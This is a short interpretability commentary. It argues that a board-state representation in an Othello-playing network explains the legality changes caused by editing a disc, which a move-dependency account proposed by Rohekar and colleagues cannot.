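Rohekar and colleagues are right that finding a board representation doesn't explain how the network computes it, although circuit studies have since traced parts of that process. The alternative they propose describes which moves depend on which others. It doesn't specify who owns the disc on D4, so unlike the board, it can't explain why editing that disc makes one move illegal and another legal.
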